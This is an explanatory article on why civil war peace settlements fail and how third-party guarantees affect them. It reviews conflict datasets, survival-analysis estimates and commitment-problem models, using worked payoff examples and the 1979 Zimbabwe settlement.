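# Civil war peace settlements and the effect of third-party guarantees

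## What is a civil war settlement, and how often does one fail?

A civil war is an armed conflict inside a state between its government and at least one organised rebel group. Some civil wars end when one side defeats the other, and others end, or at least pause, when the two sides agree to a settlement. For most of the period since the Second World War, the parties to civil wars settled far less often than states at war with each other did, and many of the settlements they reached broke down. Since the 1990s political scientists have studied why, often focusing on third-party guarantees, which are promises by an outside state or organisation to protect the parties and punish violations while they carry out a settlement. Settlements with such guarantees have tended to last longer, but it is harder to establish how much of that is due to the guarantees. The answer depends partly on what researchers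 count as a war, a settlement and a failure.

### The main terms

Researchers distinguish civil wars from lesser violence mainly by counting deaths. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, required at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, a government that took part in the fighting, and rebels who could resist it effectively. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group, produces the most commonly used data set in the field. Its thresholds are 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year for an armed conflict and 1,000 for a war (Kreutz, 2021, *UCDP Conflict Termination Dataset Codebook*).

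Kreutz also classifies how conflicts end. In a victory, one side defeats or eliminates the other, or the other capitulates. In a peace agreement, the main parties accept terms that resolve or regulate at least a central part of their dispute. A ceasefire stops the fighting but leaves the dispute unresolved. Many other conflicts are recorded as ending in "low activity", which means that deaths fell below 25 a year without any of these outcomes. A negotiated settlement is an agreement by which the warring parties intend to end their war. It usually corresponds to a peace agreement in the Uppsala data, though some researchers also count ceasefires as settlements. Walter adds that both sides must still be strong enough to keep fighting, so terms dictated to a beaten army count as a surrender.

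Most settlements provide for disarmament and demobilisation, in which armed groups hand in their weapons and disband their units. Some of the fighters may then join a common army. Many settlements also contain power-sharing rules, which give former enemies assured shares of government, army, territory or economic resources. The agreement that ended Sudan's first civil war in 1972 had both elements. It gave the south its own regional government and brought former rebels into the national army. According to Walter, the rebels delayed signing until the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie, personally guaranteed their safety while the parties carried out the terms.

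Walter counted as a guarantee any explicit or implicit promise by an outside power to protect the adversaries during that period, and graded each guarantee by strength. A public promise without troops was weak, a deployment of at least 500 soldiers was moderate, and one of at least 10,000 was strong.

A peacekeeping mission deploys international personnel to help keep a peace, and it may or may not carry a promise to enforce the settlement. Fortna, in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), distinguishes four types. Observer missions are small and unarmed, and do little more than verify whether the parties comply and report what they see, with no promise to punish violations. Traditional missions add lightly armed units, which may usually fire only in self-defence. Multidimensional missions also bring in large civilian staffs to monitor elections, train police or even run the country for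 a time. All three operate with the parties' consent. Enforcement missions do not necessarily need consent; they are generally larger and better armed, and have a mandate to impose peace by force.

An outsider's signature on an agreement is even weaker evidence of a guarantee, because a state can sign as a witness without promising to defend anyone. Badanjak, in *Third parties in peace agreements*, finds that two-thirds of formal peace agreements have at least one third-party signatory.

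### Measuring how long peace lasts

The simplest test of a settlement is whether it still holds after a chosen period. Walter chose five years, which is long enough to see whether a settlement survives the first general election, and many other researchers have used the same cut-off. The test is easy to apply but discards information. A settlement that collapses in its second month and one that collapses in its fourth year both count as failures, and one that collapses after five years counts as a success. Sudan's settlement is therefore a success in Walter's data, although the war resumed in 1983, in the settlement's eleventh year.

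Asking instead whether war ever resumed does not solve the problem. Fortna points out that this measure treats the return of war in Rwanda in 1990, after 26 years of peace, the same as its return in 1994, after less than one. It also makes recent settlements look more successful because they have had little time to fail. If a peace still holds when researchers stop collecting data, they know only that it lasted at least until then. Statisticians call such an observation "censored", as peace in Cambodia and Northern Ireland was in Fortna's data.

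Survival analysis, a method common in medical research, deals with both difficulties. It uses the length of each spell of peace, and a censored spell adds information about the years observed but none about the years after. In *Why peace endures* (2017), Caplan and Hoeffler followed 205 spells of peace after conflicts that ended from 1990 onwards, with data up to the end of 2013. Fighting had resumed in 91 of them, or 44%, by the end of the twelfth year. Another 46 were still at peace when the data ended, but had not yet reached twelve years. After allowing for these, Caplan and Hoeffler estimate that 50% of spells fail within twelve years.

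The central quantity in survival analysis is the hazard, which is the risk that peace fails at a given moment if it has lasted until then. Most studies of civil war estimate it with the Cox proportional hazards model:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard that all the cases share, x is a feature of the case (say, 1 if the settlement has a guarantee and 0 if not), and β is how strongly that feature is associated with failure. The hazard ratio, exp(β), is the risk with the feature divided by the risk without it. A ratio of 1 means no difference, 2 means double the risk and 0.5 means half.

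Suppose that, each year, 10% of the unguaranteed settlements still standing break down. After five years, 0.9⁵, or 59%, will have survived. If guarantees halve the risk of breakdown at every point (a hazard ratio of 0.5), the surviving share of guaranteed settlements is the square root of the unguaranteed share, or 77%. Failures within five years therefore fall by somewhat less than half, from 41% to 23%. After twenty years the surviving shares are 12% and 35%, so if the underlying risk is this high and never declines, most settlements eventually fail even when guarantees halve it.

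The example also relies on the model's main assumption, that the hazard ratio stays the same over time. If a guarantee matters a great deal in the first two years and hardly at all in the tenth, a single hazard ratio won't show that difference.

### How often settlements happen, and how often peace fails

Walter found that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 20% of civil wars. The parties held formal peace negotiations in 17 of the 41 civil wars and drafted a ceasefire in nearly all of those 17, but only eight of the 41 wars ended in a settlement.

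Walter's 20% figure counts only settlements that kept the peace for five years. In seven more wars, including those in Laos, Vietnam and Chad, the parties signed treaties that broke down within a year, and Walter classed these wars by their eventual military winner. Including these treaties raises the total to 15 of the 41 wars, and just under half of those 15 settlements failed.

*Stabilizing Peace after Civil War* (2001), by Caroline Hartzell, Matthew Hoddie and Donald Rothchild, covers only peace that began with a negotiated settlement. Caplan and Hoeffler note in their review of the field that settlements with third-party security guarantees were among the most durable. Fortna studied peace after civil wars of every outcome, including victories and informal truces, mainly to find the effect of peacekeepers. War between the same parties resumed in 47 of these 115 cases since 1944, and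 in 20 of the 55 that began after the Cold War.

Studies with the lower Uppsala threshold cover many more conflicts. Joakim Kreutz, who compiles the Uppsala data on endings, examined 357 endings between 1946 and 2012 in a 2015 briefing paper for the German development institute IDOS. He found that only 43% led to ten years of peace. United Nations University's *Civil War Trends and the Changing Nature of Armed Conflict* gives the bleakest figure, with 60% of conflicts in the early 2000s relapsing within five years.

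| Source | What it covers | Period allowed for failure | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortna | 115 spells of peace after civil wars of all outcomes, since 1944 | To the end of the data | 41% |
| Caplan and Hoeffler | 205 spells of peace after armed conflicts of all outcomes, 1990–2013 | 5 years | 34% |
| Caplan and Hoeffler | The same 205 spells | 12 years | 50% |
| IDOS | Peace agreements only, 1946–2012 | 10 years | 52% |
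| IDOS | Endings of all kinds, 1946–2012 | 10 years | 57% |
| United Nations University | Conflicts in the early 2000s | 5 years | 60% |

Much of the spread probably comes from the counting rules. In the Uppsala data, a conflict episode ends when an active year is followed by a year with fewer than 25 deaths, and a new episode begins if the fighting picks up again. A small rebellion near the threshold can therefore "end" and "relapse" several times with little change in the level of violence. Caplan and Hoeffler cite the Palipehutu rebellion in Burundi, which appears as four separate episodes between 1965 and 2008. The FARC rebellion in Colombia, which passed the threshold every year from 1964 to 2013, counts as a single episode and adds no failures to the total.

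A dataset's rules can also exclude a breakdown of peace. In East Timor in 2006, violence killed 38 people and drove 150,000 from their homes. Many observers regard it as a failure of the peace, but it does not appear in the Uppsala data, perhaps because the opposition was not a formally organised group.

Roughly half of civil war settlements have broken down within ten years. Toft found in *Ending Civil Wars* (2010) that wars ended by settlement were more likely to recur than wars ended by victory. The IDOS figures show the same pattern, with 61% of victories leading to a decade of peace, compared with 48% of peace agreements and 47% of ceasefires.

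This does not isolate the effect of negotiating, because victories and peace agreements end very different kinds of war. In the IDOS data, victories came after about six months of fighting on average, and peace agreements after nearly five years. Only nine victories came in conflicts that had lasted five years or more. Long wars leave more victims, more destruction and more people organised for fighting, so the parties to a settlement usually start from a worse position than the winner of a short war. Comparisons between settlements with and without guarantors have the same problem.

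### How endings have changed since 1990

The end of the Cold War sharply changed how civil wars ended. *How Civil Wars End* (Howard and Stark, 2018) uses the Uppsala data and counts both peace agreements and ceasefires as settlements. Victories made up about 55% of endings from 1946 to 1989 but 18% from 1990 to 2001, when settlements became the most common ending, at 38%. From 2002 to 2013, victories rose to 22% and settlements fell to 32%.

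Howard and Stark attribute the first shift to a new international norm. After 1990 the United States and its allies came to believe that civil wars ought to end in negotiation, and they sent mediators. After the attacks of September 2001, reluctance to bargain with terrorists conflicted with that norm. About 11% of the wars that ended in settlement or low activity after 2001 involved a group on the American list of foreign terrorist organisations, compared with about 41% of those that ended in victory or were ongoing in 2013. This fits their explanation, though listed groups may have been harder to reach terms with anyway.

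These figures change a lot if ceasefires count as settlements. In Caplan and Hoeffler's breakdown for 1990 to 2013, only 15% of conflicts ended in a peace agreement, while 20% ended in a ceasefire, 19% in victory and 43% in low activity. Most ceasefires also do not end the conflict. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* covers 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020, about twenty per conflict, including some that were verbal and some that only one side declared.

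Since then, clear endings have become less common. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026), the share of state-based conflicts (those in which at least one party is a government, including wars between states) that ended in a peace agreement fell from 23% in the 1970s to about 4% in the 2010s. The share that ended in clear victory fell from 49% to 9%. Most of the difference went to conflicts classed as ending in low activity, which rose from around 20% of endings in the 1970s to nearly 70% in the 2010s, according to Vision of Humanity's *The Rise of Endless Wars*, from the same institute. Some of these conflicts have frozen and may flare up again. Others may have effectively ended, since the category includes cases where an army offensive succeeded or a rebel group turned to non-violent methods.

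The Peace Research Institute Oslo counted 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946, Africanews reported in *Global conflicts hit record high in 2025, study finds* (2026). Eight of them were between states.

The number of documents signed can be a misleading measure of how much peace is being made. PA-X, a database at the University of Edinburgh, holds 2,257 agreements from 1990 to 2025, according to PeaceRep's *PA-X Peace Agreement Database and Dataset now updated to Version 10* (2026). It counts texts, and one peace process can produce dozens. Of the 63 agreements signed in 2025, 30 came from Colombia and 11 from the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Peace Accords Matrix, at the University of Notre Dame, includes only comprehensive agreements and tracks, year by year, how far the parties carry out each provision.

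Comprehensive agreements have become rare. PeaceRep's *New data reports highlight the changing nature of peacemaking* describes recent agreements as shorter and less ambitious than earlier ones, and *Peace Agreements in 2024* (Badanjak, Amaya-Panche and colleagues, 2025) found no new comprehensive agreement worldwide in 2023 or 2024. Most of what researchers know about guarantees therefore comes from older settlements, especially those of the 1990s and early 2000s.

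## Why do sides that both prefer peace fail to keep an agreement, and what could a guarantor change?

Civil wars are usually so destructive that some compromise would leave both sides better off than more fighting. Yet the sides often fail to reach one, or sign one and then go back to war. The most influential explanation is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal, but at least one will later gain by breaking it and so cannot credibly promise to keep it. The problem is acute in civil wars because the rebels usually have to disarm, after which they cannot punish a government that breaks its word. An outside guarantor could in principle punish the government on their behalf.

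### Why rebels refuse a deal they would prefer

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that because war is destructive, two sides that fight have less to share afterwards than if they had settled beforehand. Unless leaders enjoy fighting for its own sake, there should be deals that both prefer to war. To explain war between rational leaders, one has to show what stops them from reaching or keeping such a deal. Fearon was writing about wars between states, but the same argument applies to civil wars.

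An invented example makes the problem concrete. Suppose that peace gives the two sides 100 to divide, and that they value the possible outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Government | Rebels |
|---|---|---|
| The war goes on | 40 | 30 |
| Both sides keep the deal | 55 | 45 |
| The rebels disarm and the government betrays them | 90 | 5 |

Each side is 15 better off with the deal than with war. But once the rebels had disarmed, the government would get 90 by breaking the deal and only 55 by keeping it, so it would break it. The rebels foresee this. Betrayal would leave them with 5, while war gives them 30, so they keep their weapons and the war goes on, even though both sides wanted the deal and understood each other perfectly.

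In practice the rebels may not be sure that the government would betray them, since its leaders may be honest or their own supporters may restrain them. If the rebels put the chance of betrayal at q, disarming is worth 45(1 − q) + 5q, or 45 − 40q. That is less than the 30 they get from war whenever q is above 0.375. Rebels who put the chance of betrayal at 40% will therefore refuse to disarm, even though they think the government will probably keep its word.

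Better terms for the government don't solve the problem, because it would keep the agreement only with a share of at least 90. That would leave the rebels with at most 10, well below what they get from fighting. So this conflict has no self-enforcing agreement, meaning one that each side gains by keeping even without an outside enforcer. Fearon derived a similar result for states. If the advantage of attacking first is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful bargain is self-enforcing, even though many would be better for both sides than war.

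Walter argued that civil wars create this situation far more often than wars between states do. When two states make peace, each keeps its army and withdraws behind its own border, where it can build fortifications, find allies or insist on a buffer zone. If the other side attacks anyway, it is in roughly the same position as before the settlement. The parties to a civil war have to live in one state, normally with one army, so to comply with the settlement they must give up the forces they could have used to enforce it.

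Fearon and Laitin (2008), in *Civil war termination*, offer one explanation of why a government would want to crush former enemies who have stopped fighting. In their model, the two sides can try power-sharing at any time, but it breaks down at once and one of them takes full control. Each side's chance of doing so matches its share of office. The winner then eliminates the loser if the effort required is small enough, because a loser left intact would go back to war. Fearon and Laitin call this a matter of "prudence rather than passion". The sides cannot credibly promise not to grab power, not to destroy the loser afterwards or, on the loser's part, not to rebel again. If they could make any one of these promises credibly, they would not have to fight until one side won.

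Both sides in the model will risk power-sharing only if

2c ≥ sd + k(1 − sδ)

where c is what each side pays for another period of fighting, s is the chance that the period ends in stalemate, d is the harm that a defeated side suffers in every later period, k is the cost of eliminating a loser, and δ is the weight that the sides give to the next period relative to this one. Fighting is costly, but each stalemate also puts off the day when one side is at the other's mercy. In many guerrilla wars fighting is cheap, stalemate is likely and defeat is terrible, so both sides prefer to fight on.

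The commitment problem can also arise without disarmament. *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?* (Fearon 2004) examines governments that offer a region autonomy while they are weak, perhaps after a coup or an economic collapse. The rebels expect the government to take the autonomy back when it recovers, so they fight while it is still weak. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) treats this as one case of a more general mechanism, in which a large and rapid shift in power leaves the side gaining strength unable to credibly promise that it will keep an agreement.

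This version of the problem is harder for a guarantor to solve. Foreign troops who stay for two years while the fighters disarm can protect the rebels through the dangerous period Walter described, but they do much less to enforce a promise the government will want to break in year ten.

### Rival explanations

Some scholars attribute the failure of peace talks to private information. Each side knows more about its own strength than its enemy does, and has a reason to exaggerate it. Suppose the government in the example believes that war is worth only 15 to the rebels, and so offers them 20. They refuse, because war is actually worth 30 to them. Telling the government this would not help, since a weaker group would say the same. They could prove their strength by revealing their fighters and weapons depots, but Walter (1999) pointed out in *Designing Transitions from Civil War* that this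 would also help the government attack them.

Private information probably explains much of the fighting early in a war. It is a less convincing explanation for long wars, and many civil wars are long. In a 2004 article, Fearon estimated that civil wars since 1945 lasted about 11 years on average. He argued that after several years of much the same fighting, each side knows fairly well what the other can do. Private information also explains why parties fail to sign a settlement better than it explains why they abandon one. Walter's data include seven wars whose treaties soon collapsed, and Walter later classed five of them (Greece, China, Laos, Chad and Uganda) as having had a settlement that dealt with the issues behind the war.

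The pure commitment explanation has a weakness, which Fearon (2007) acknowledged in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*. The explanation implies that wars should end only when one side wins or when something from outside makes a deal enforceable. But perhaps a third of civil wars end in negotiated settlements, and not all of those had a guarantor. The sides also often seem to have learned something from the fighting before they settled.

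Fearon's model combines the two explanations. The government doesn't know whether the rebels are weak enough to be destroyed, and would like to find out by making a low offer that only weak rebels would accept. But accepting would reveal that they are weak, and nothing would then stop the government from cutting the offer further. Weak rebels therefore refuse too, unless the first offer is very generous, in which case strong rebels would be tempted to accept it and return to war later. If both sides care enough about the future, no offer separates weak rebels from strong ones, so the government has to learn by fighting. The longer the rebels survive, the more likely the government thinks they are to be strong, until it makes an offer that either type would accept. The model therefore explains how a long war can pass without serious offers and still end in a stable settlement.

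Another common explanation is that the stakes are indivisible. A country can have only one government and one national army, so compromise may be impossible. Fearon doubted in his 1995 article that this is often the real obstacle, since the parties can usually trade one issue for another, pay compensation or take turns. Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is itself a commitment problem. If the two sides in the example could not divide the 100, they could still toss a coin for it, which would be worth 50 to each and so better than war for both. But the loser, still armed, would rather fight than accept nothing.

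Of the 70 wars for control of the central government that Fearon and Laitin classified as finished, only nine, or 13%, ended in power-sharing. Of the 48 finished wars over a region, 11, or 23%, ended in a stalemate and a deal that gave the rebels substantial autonomy. Regions may be easier to divide than governments, but regional rebels can also more often keep some forces of their own, and either could explain the difference.

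Other scholars see civil wars as conflicts over identity, in which groups hate each other and will not bargain, and expect ethnic and religious wars to be the hardest to end. In Fearon's 2004 data, ethnic wars did last about 60% longer than other civil wars, although the difference was not statistically significant. Most of it disappeared when he accounted for one type of conflict, in which a minority on the country's periphery fights over land with settlers whom the state supports. Fearon explains these wars, too, as a commitment problem, because both sides know that a government under pressure to help the settlers will find it hard to honour a promise of regional autonomy. His data measure how long wars last, so they are only indirect evidence about why settlements break down.

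Finally, the sides may have incompatible aims, or one of them may not want peace. If the government valued total victory so highly that war was worth 75 to it, no division of 100 could satisfy both sides. Leaders in this position may still negotiate to please a foreign patron or to gain time. After talks failed in 1974, a Zimbabwean rebel leader complained that the prime minister was only "playing for time" until he retired. A guarantor can do little in such cases. Walter said that outside guarantees will work only if the adversaries are looking for an alternative to war.

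### What a guarantor changes

Suppose now that an outside power promises to punish the government if it betrays the disarmed rebels. The government believes that the outsider will act with probability p, and that the punishment would cost it 70. Betrayal is then worth 90 − 70p on average, while keeping the deal is still worth 55. The government will keep its promise if

90 − 70p ≤ 55, or p ≥ 0.5

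At that point the rebels can disarm safely, and both sides get the deal they wanted. The guarantor never has to use force as long as everyone believes it would.

The probability of punishment multiplied by the loss it imposes must be at least 35. If the guarantor could impose a loss of 100, a probability of 0.35 would be enough. If it could impose a loss of at most 30, even certain punishment would not be enough.

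A guarantee below the threshold has no effect in this example. At p = 0.4, betrayal is still worth 62 to the government, so the rebels fight on. Real cases are probably less clear-cut, because neither the rebels nor the guarantor can know exactly how much a government would gain by cheating. A somewhat stronger guarantee would then deter somewhat more governments. Even so, a weak guarantee may have much less than half the effect of one twice as strong.

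Verification by itself does not change what the government gains or loses by breaking the agreement. It can help if observers warn the rebels early enough for them to recover their weapons or leave their camps, because the government then gains less from betrayal. It can also help if other countries respond to the observers' report by cutting off aid. But rebels who have already sent their fighters home may be no better able to resist an attack if they learn of it a day sooner.

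Walter's 1997 article was mainly about outsiders who enforce a settlement. By 1999 Walter wrote of outsiders who "verify or enforce" demobilisation, and Walter's book *Committing to Peace* (2002) also treats verification and enforcement together. This broader definition makes it harder to tell whether guarantees work because of the threat of punishment. Dwyer's *Window for Peace* (2017) separates the two, and notes that the United Nations agreed to monitor and verify demobilisation in both Angola (1991) and Mozambique (1992). Angola went back to war, while peace in Mozambique lasted for more than twenty years.

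### Letting the rebels keep some forces

The parties can also make betrayal less attractive. Suppose that the settlement lets the rebels keep part of their forces, so that a government that betrays them gets only 60 instead of 90. With the same punishment as before, the government will keep its promise if

60 − 70p ≤ 55, or p ≥ 5/70, which is about 0.07

A guarantor is now enough even if the government expects it to intervene only one time in ten. The better the rebels can resist betrayal themselves, the less they need anyone else to deter it, so power-sharing and guarantees can substitute for each other.

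The parties might even manage without a guarantor by changing the terms. If the government got 60 and the rebels 40, the government would no longer gain by cheating, and both sides would still be better off than at war. With full disarmament, no division of the 100 could achieve this.

Walter described several ways for former enemies to keep some military power after a settlement. They can fill the new army with equal numbers from each side, or combine one side's officers with the other side's soldiers. They can let fighters demobilise without handing in their weapons, or give each side a region that it polices itself. Guaranteed cabinet posts similarly let each side keep some political power. These posts matter because even a guarantor that stays until disarmament is safely complete may leave before the first elected government has a chance to exclude its rivals.

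Fearon and Laitin's model leads to the same conclusion by a different argument. In the model, stable power-sharing becomes possible when eliminating the loser would be too difficult to be worthwhile, for example because the rebels can retreat to mountains or have strong local support. These advantages give rebels some protection whatever the settlement's terms on weapons.

Letting rebels keep their forces, however, leaves the country with rival armies, which most settlements are supposed to end. Each side may also see the other's troops as preparation for an attack. Although only the government can cheat in the example, rebels in a real settlement may be able to use the forces they keep to seize territory or power, so the arrangement has to protect the government too.

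### Could the sides disarm step by step?

Walter argued that disarming gradually, with each step depending on the other side's last one, only postpones the problem. However small the steps, a group eventually reaches a point where it can no longer defend itself, and an enemy who means to attack can wait until then.

Suppose the rebels hand in their weapons in five equal steps. Keeping the deal is worth 55 to the government, while its payoff from betrayal rises evenly from 40 when the rebels are fully armed to 90 when they have no weapons left. After the first step betrayal is worth 50, which is less than keeping the deal. After the second it is worth 60, and the government would strike. The rebels can foresee this, so they stop after the first step. They learn little from the government's good behaviour up to that point, because a government planning to betray them would have behaved the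 same way.

If the government also reduces its army at each step, the balance between the two sides need not change so much. But each side must then know what the other still has, and weapons are easy to hide. Walter also observed that the fewer weapons the parties have, the more they worry about small violations. A hidden force of five hundred fighters that matters little when each side has ten thousand can decide the outcome when each is supposed to have none.

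Walter also claimed that groups will refuse even a plan that is 95% free of risk. The numbers used here don't support that, since these rebels accept any risk up to 37.5%. They would refuse a 5% risk only if betrayal were worth less than −255 to them, a loss about twenty times as large as the 15 they stand to gain from peace. Leaders who expect a massacre may well value betrayal that low, but those who expect exile or a few years in prison probably don't, and might accept a settlement without any guarantee.

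In a note to his 2004 article, Fearon asked why the rebels must disarm completely rather than keep their guns and agree not to use them. In the example, they can hand in 30% of their weapons before the government has any reason to cheat. Gradual disarmament that stops there is a settlement in which the rebels keep some of their forces. Walter's argument applies fully only when the parties insist on a single army and one side ends up controlling it.

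### Do repetition and reputation keep promises?

People who deal with each other repeatedly often keep their promises without enforcement, because cheating today would lose them cooperation tomorrow. If the figures in the example are yearly payoffs and betrayed rebels can go back to war after a year, a government that cheats gets 90 in the first year and 40 in every later year, while one that keeps the deal gets 55 every year. The government does at least as well by keeping the deal if it values next year's payoff at 70% or more of the same payoff this year.

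If the government can destroy the rebels when it cheats, this no longer works, because it then gets 90 every year and will cheat however much it cares about the future. Fearon gave the example of two gunslingers who would both prefer to live in peace, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of later retaliation can't restrain either of them, because whoever is shot will be dead and unable to retaliate.

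Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how likely the rebels are to survive. In the example, the government will keep its word only if that probability, multiplied by the weight it gives to next year, is at least 0.7. If it values next year at 90% of this year, the rebels must have at least a 78% chance of surviving betrayal and returning to war. In Fearon's 2007 model, too, many different peace deals can sustain themselves if the government cannot eliminate the rebels and both sides are patient enough. The argument from repeated dealings is therefore a good reply to Walter where the rebels have rough terrain, loyal supporters or forces of their own, but a poor one where disarmament would leave them defenceless.

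A government might also worry about its reputation. If the damage from betrayal came to 35 or more, through lost aid or trouble with other rebel groups that no longer trusted it, the government would keep the deal without a guarantor. Rulers who depend on foreign donors have some reason to keep their agreements, but a government that breaks one can blame the rebels, and outsiders may not know whom to believe. Reputation can also work against peace. Fearon pointed out that a leader who compromises in one dispute may look weak to future opponents, so a government with several restive regions may decide to fight the first rebels even when settling with them would otherwise leave it better off.

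### Why should anyone believe the guarantor?

A guarantor makes its promise when the settlement is signed, but has to act on it only if someone breaks the terms. By then it may prefer to stay out. The guarantor therefore has a commitment problem of its own, and its promise is credible only if it will gain more by intervening than by staying out.

The value of p in the example depends on this choice. Suppose upholding the settlement is worth 30 to the guarantor, and its loss from intervening is equally likely to be any figure from 10 to 50. The guarantor will intervene if the loss is below 30, which happens half the time. So p is 0.5, just enough to protect rebels who disarm completely. If upholding the settlement is later worth only 20 to the guarantor, p falls to 0.25 and the government's promise to them is no longer credible. Rebels who had kept some of their forces would still be protected,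 since they need a p of only about 0.07.

Walter set three conditions for a credible guarantee:

- **Self-interest.** The guarantor must have its own reasons to uphold the settlement, such as an alliance, investments, a strategic interest or old colonial ties.
- **Sufficient force.** It must be willing to fight and strong enough to punish whichever side breaks the terms. Walter's examples include Britain in Zimbabwe and Ethiopia in Sudan.
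- **Signals of resolve.** It should show in advance that it will act, by stationing enough troops to deter an attack or by placing a smaller force where any attack would draw it in. Governments can also approve further action before it becomes necessary.

A guarantor that has its own interests in the country and has signalled its resolve is more likely to punish a side that breaks the agreement, and one with sufficient force can punish more severely. The expected punishment is its probability multiplied by its severity, so a great power with no interest in the country may offer less protection than a determined neighbour with a modest army.

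Walter's conditions can also conflict, because an outsider with a strong interest in a country often has a favourite there and may punish only the other side. Syria met all three conditions in Lebanon, and Walter counted its 1976 intervention as a guarantee. But Fearon and Laitin describe the 1991 peace, which Syrian troops oversaw, as shifting benefits towards Syria's clients. They classify it as a foreign protectorate or suppression, not as power-sharing. Walter conceded that a very large foreign force makes it harder to distinguish a settlement that the parties reached from one that an outsider imposed.

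Few outsiders meet all three conditions, so their promises vary. Dwyer studied decisions to give guarantees in conflicts between 1989 and 2014, defining guarantees more broadly to include missions that only verify or assist with disarmament. A potential guarantor's interests affected whether it made a promise, and its capacity affected which kind. ECOWAS, a West African regional organisation, promised in 1998 to enforce the settlement in Guinea-Bissau. The United Nations promised Guatemala only monitoring and practical help in 1996, and the Republic of Congo got no guarantee in 1999. Dwyer also found that outsiders were more likely to give guarantees when they thought the parties preferred a settlement to more fighting. Such parties might have kept the peace anyway, which makes it harder to measure the effect of guarantees.

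Even a credible guarantee can do harm if it protects one side from the consequences of its own behaviour, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose the rebels could use forces they have kept to seize land, raising their share from 45 to 65 and leaving the government with 35. Without a guarantor, the government would return to war, which is worth 40 to it. War would leave the rebels with only 30, so they would not seize the land. Now suppose a guarantor has a 0.5 probability of punishing any government offensive, even one the rebels provoked, and the punishment would reduce the government's payoff by 70. War would then be worth only 5 to the government, so it would accept the loss of land, and the rebels would gain by seizing it. A government that expects this will refuse to sign, because 35 is less than the 40 it gets from fighting.

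The remedy is to make protection conditional, so that rebels who break the terms lose it and face punishment themselves. The guarantor then needs reliable verification to know who broke the terms first, and it must be willing to act against the side it prefers.

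## Do settlements really collapse during disarmament?

Some settlements stall while fighters are disarming or shortly before, as we would expect if fear of being left defenceless destroys them, but several of the best-known collapses came at other points. Angola's settlement broke down in 1992 after an election, when the government had disbanded most of its army and the rebels had kept most of theirs. Rwanda's collapsed in 1994 before either side had begun to disarm.

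The timing of a collapse can't settle the question alone, because rebels who foresee the danger of disarming may stop complying long before they reach that stage. It also matters who breaks the agreement. A frightened party should balk when it is about to become weaker, and should cooperate more readily if outsiders protect it. A party that wants to win should attack when its enemy is weak, and an offer of protection should do little to change that. In practice the two motives are hard to separate, because each side mainly fears that the other wants to win.

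### When settlements fail

An agreement can fail before the parties sign it, while their fighters assemble and disarm, while the two armies merge, at the first election, or years later. Walter's cases give a rough idea of how often the early failures happen. Of the 17 wars with formal talks, two ended without a signed treaty, Nigeria and Nicaragua (1978–79), and in seven the parties signed a treaty that soon collapsed. So once talks had begun, peace efforts failed more often after signing than before. But the parties carried out the seven failed treaties only partly or not at all, and in many of these cases they probably never got as far as disarming.

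Fear can also prevent a treaty. In Nigeria, the Ibo rebels refused a ceasefire because they expected the government to massacre them, although the government had offered an amnesty and mostly Ibo police in Ibo areas. The government refused a ceasefire because it expected the rebels to use the pause to rearm. No massacre followed when the rebels surrendered in 1970, which suggests that even mistaken fear can block a settlement.

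The best evidence on later failures comes from the Peace Accords Matrix, the Notre Dame database of comprehensive agreements. Quinn and Sharif (2022), in *Patterns of Armed Conflict Recurrence among Peace Agreement Signatories*, found that three out of four such agreements kept the peace among their signatories. After wars over control of the central government, renewed fighting most often began in the first year, and a government faction usually started it. After wars over territory, fighting most often resumed after more than five years, and a rebel faction usually started it, often because the parties had failed to carry out long-term promises about autonomy.

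Wars over government fit Walter's theory fairly well, since settlements fail early and the government, which Walter expects to betray disarmed rebels, usually causes the failure. Fearon's account, in which a government grants autonomy while it is weak and takes it back when it recovers, is a better fit for wars over territory. Gates, Nygård and Trappeniers (2016) similarly distinguish the years just after a war, when they find that peacekeepers help most, from the long run, when peace depends on political reform.

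However, a settlement that fails in its first year may fail before disarmament is under way. In Angola, soldiers officially began to demobilise ten months after the signing, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Demobilization* entry for the country, and in Mozambique they began after seventeen months. If other countries are as slow, many first-year failures happen before anyone has given up many weapons. That could mean that the parties foresaw the danger of disarming and stopped, or equally that some leaders signed without intending to comply.

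Mack reports that violence recurred after 32% of peace agreements between 1950 and 2004, but that groups that had never signed sometimes started it. Nobody had asked those groups to disarm, so the violence they started had nothing to do with the signatories' fears.

Leaders may also want to keep an agreement but be unable to. *UN involvement and civil war peace agreement implementation* (Maekawa, Arı and Gizelis) calls this involuntary defection and contrasts two deals that collapsed in 1974. In Northern Ireland, the British government and the Ulster Unionist leaders could not carry out a power-sharing agreement over the opposition of hardline loyalists. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's government deliberately broke its promise of autonomy to the Kurds and then defeated them. Using data on agreements from 1989 to 2010, the paper also found that parties carried out less of what they had promised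 in countries where people vote by group loyalty rather than on politicians' performance. Elections can therefore endanger a settlement whether or not the parties have disarmed.

### Zimbabwe: outside troops at the assembly points

In Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, a white minority government fought the Patriotic Front, an alliance of two black nationalist guerrilla movements. Leaders on both sides said openly that they could not let the other control the army during a transition. In 1976 Ian Smith, the prime minister, called white control of the army and police a make-or-break demand, in case "the African side goes back on this agreement". Robert Mugabe, who led one of the guerrilla movements, said it would be ridiculous to entrust his people's security to the settlers who were murdering them. In 1977 he added that he would rather Smith held every seat in parliament and the guerrillas held the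 army than the reverse.

The settlement they reached in London in 1979 addressed these fears. A British governor was to run the country until the election. The guerrillas would gather at assembly points far from the Rhodesian army's bases and often near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia, so that they could escape if attacked. The whites kept control of the air force, held a fifth of the seats in the lower house, and could hold British citizenship, so they could leave too. Even so, as Walter recounts, the Patriotic Front signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and keep them there until a new government took office. Mugabe later called their presence in the assembly areas the "really vital element", because it stopped Rhodesian forces from attacking.

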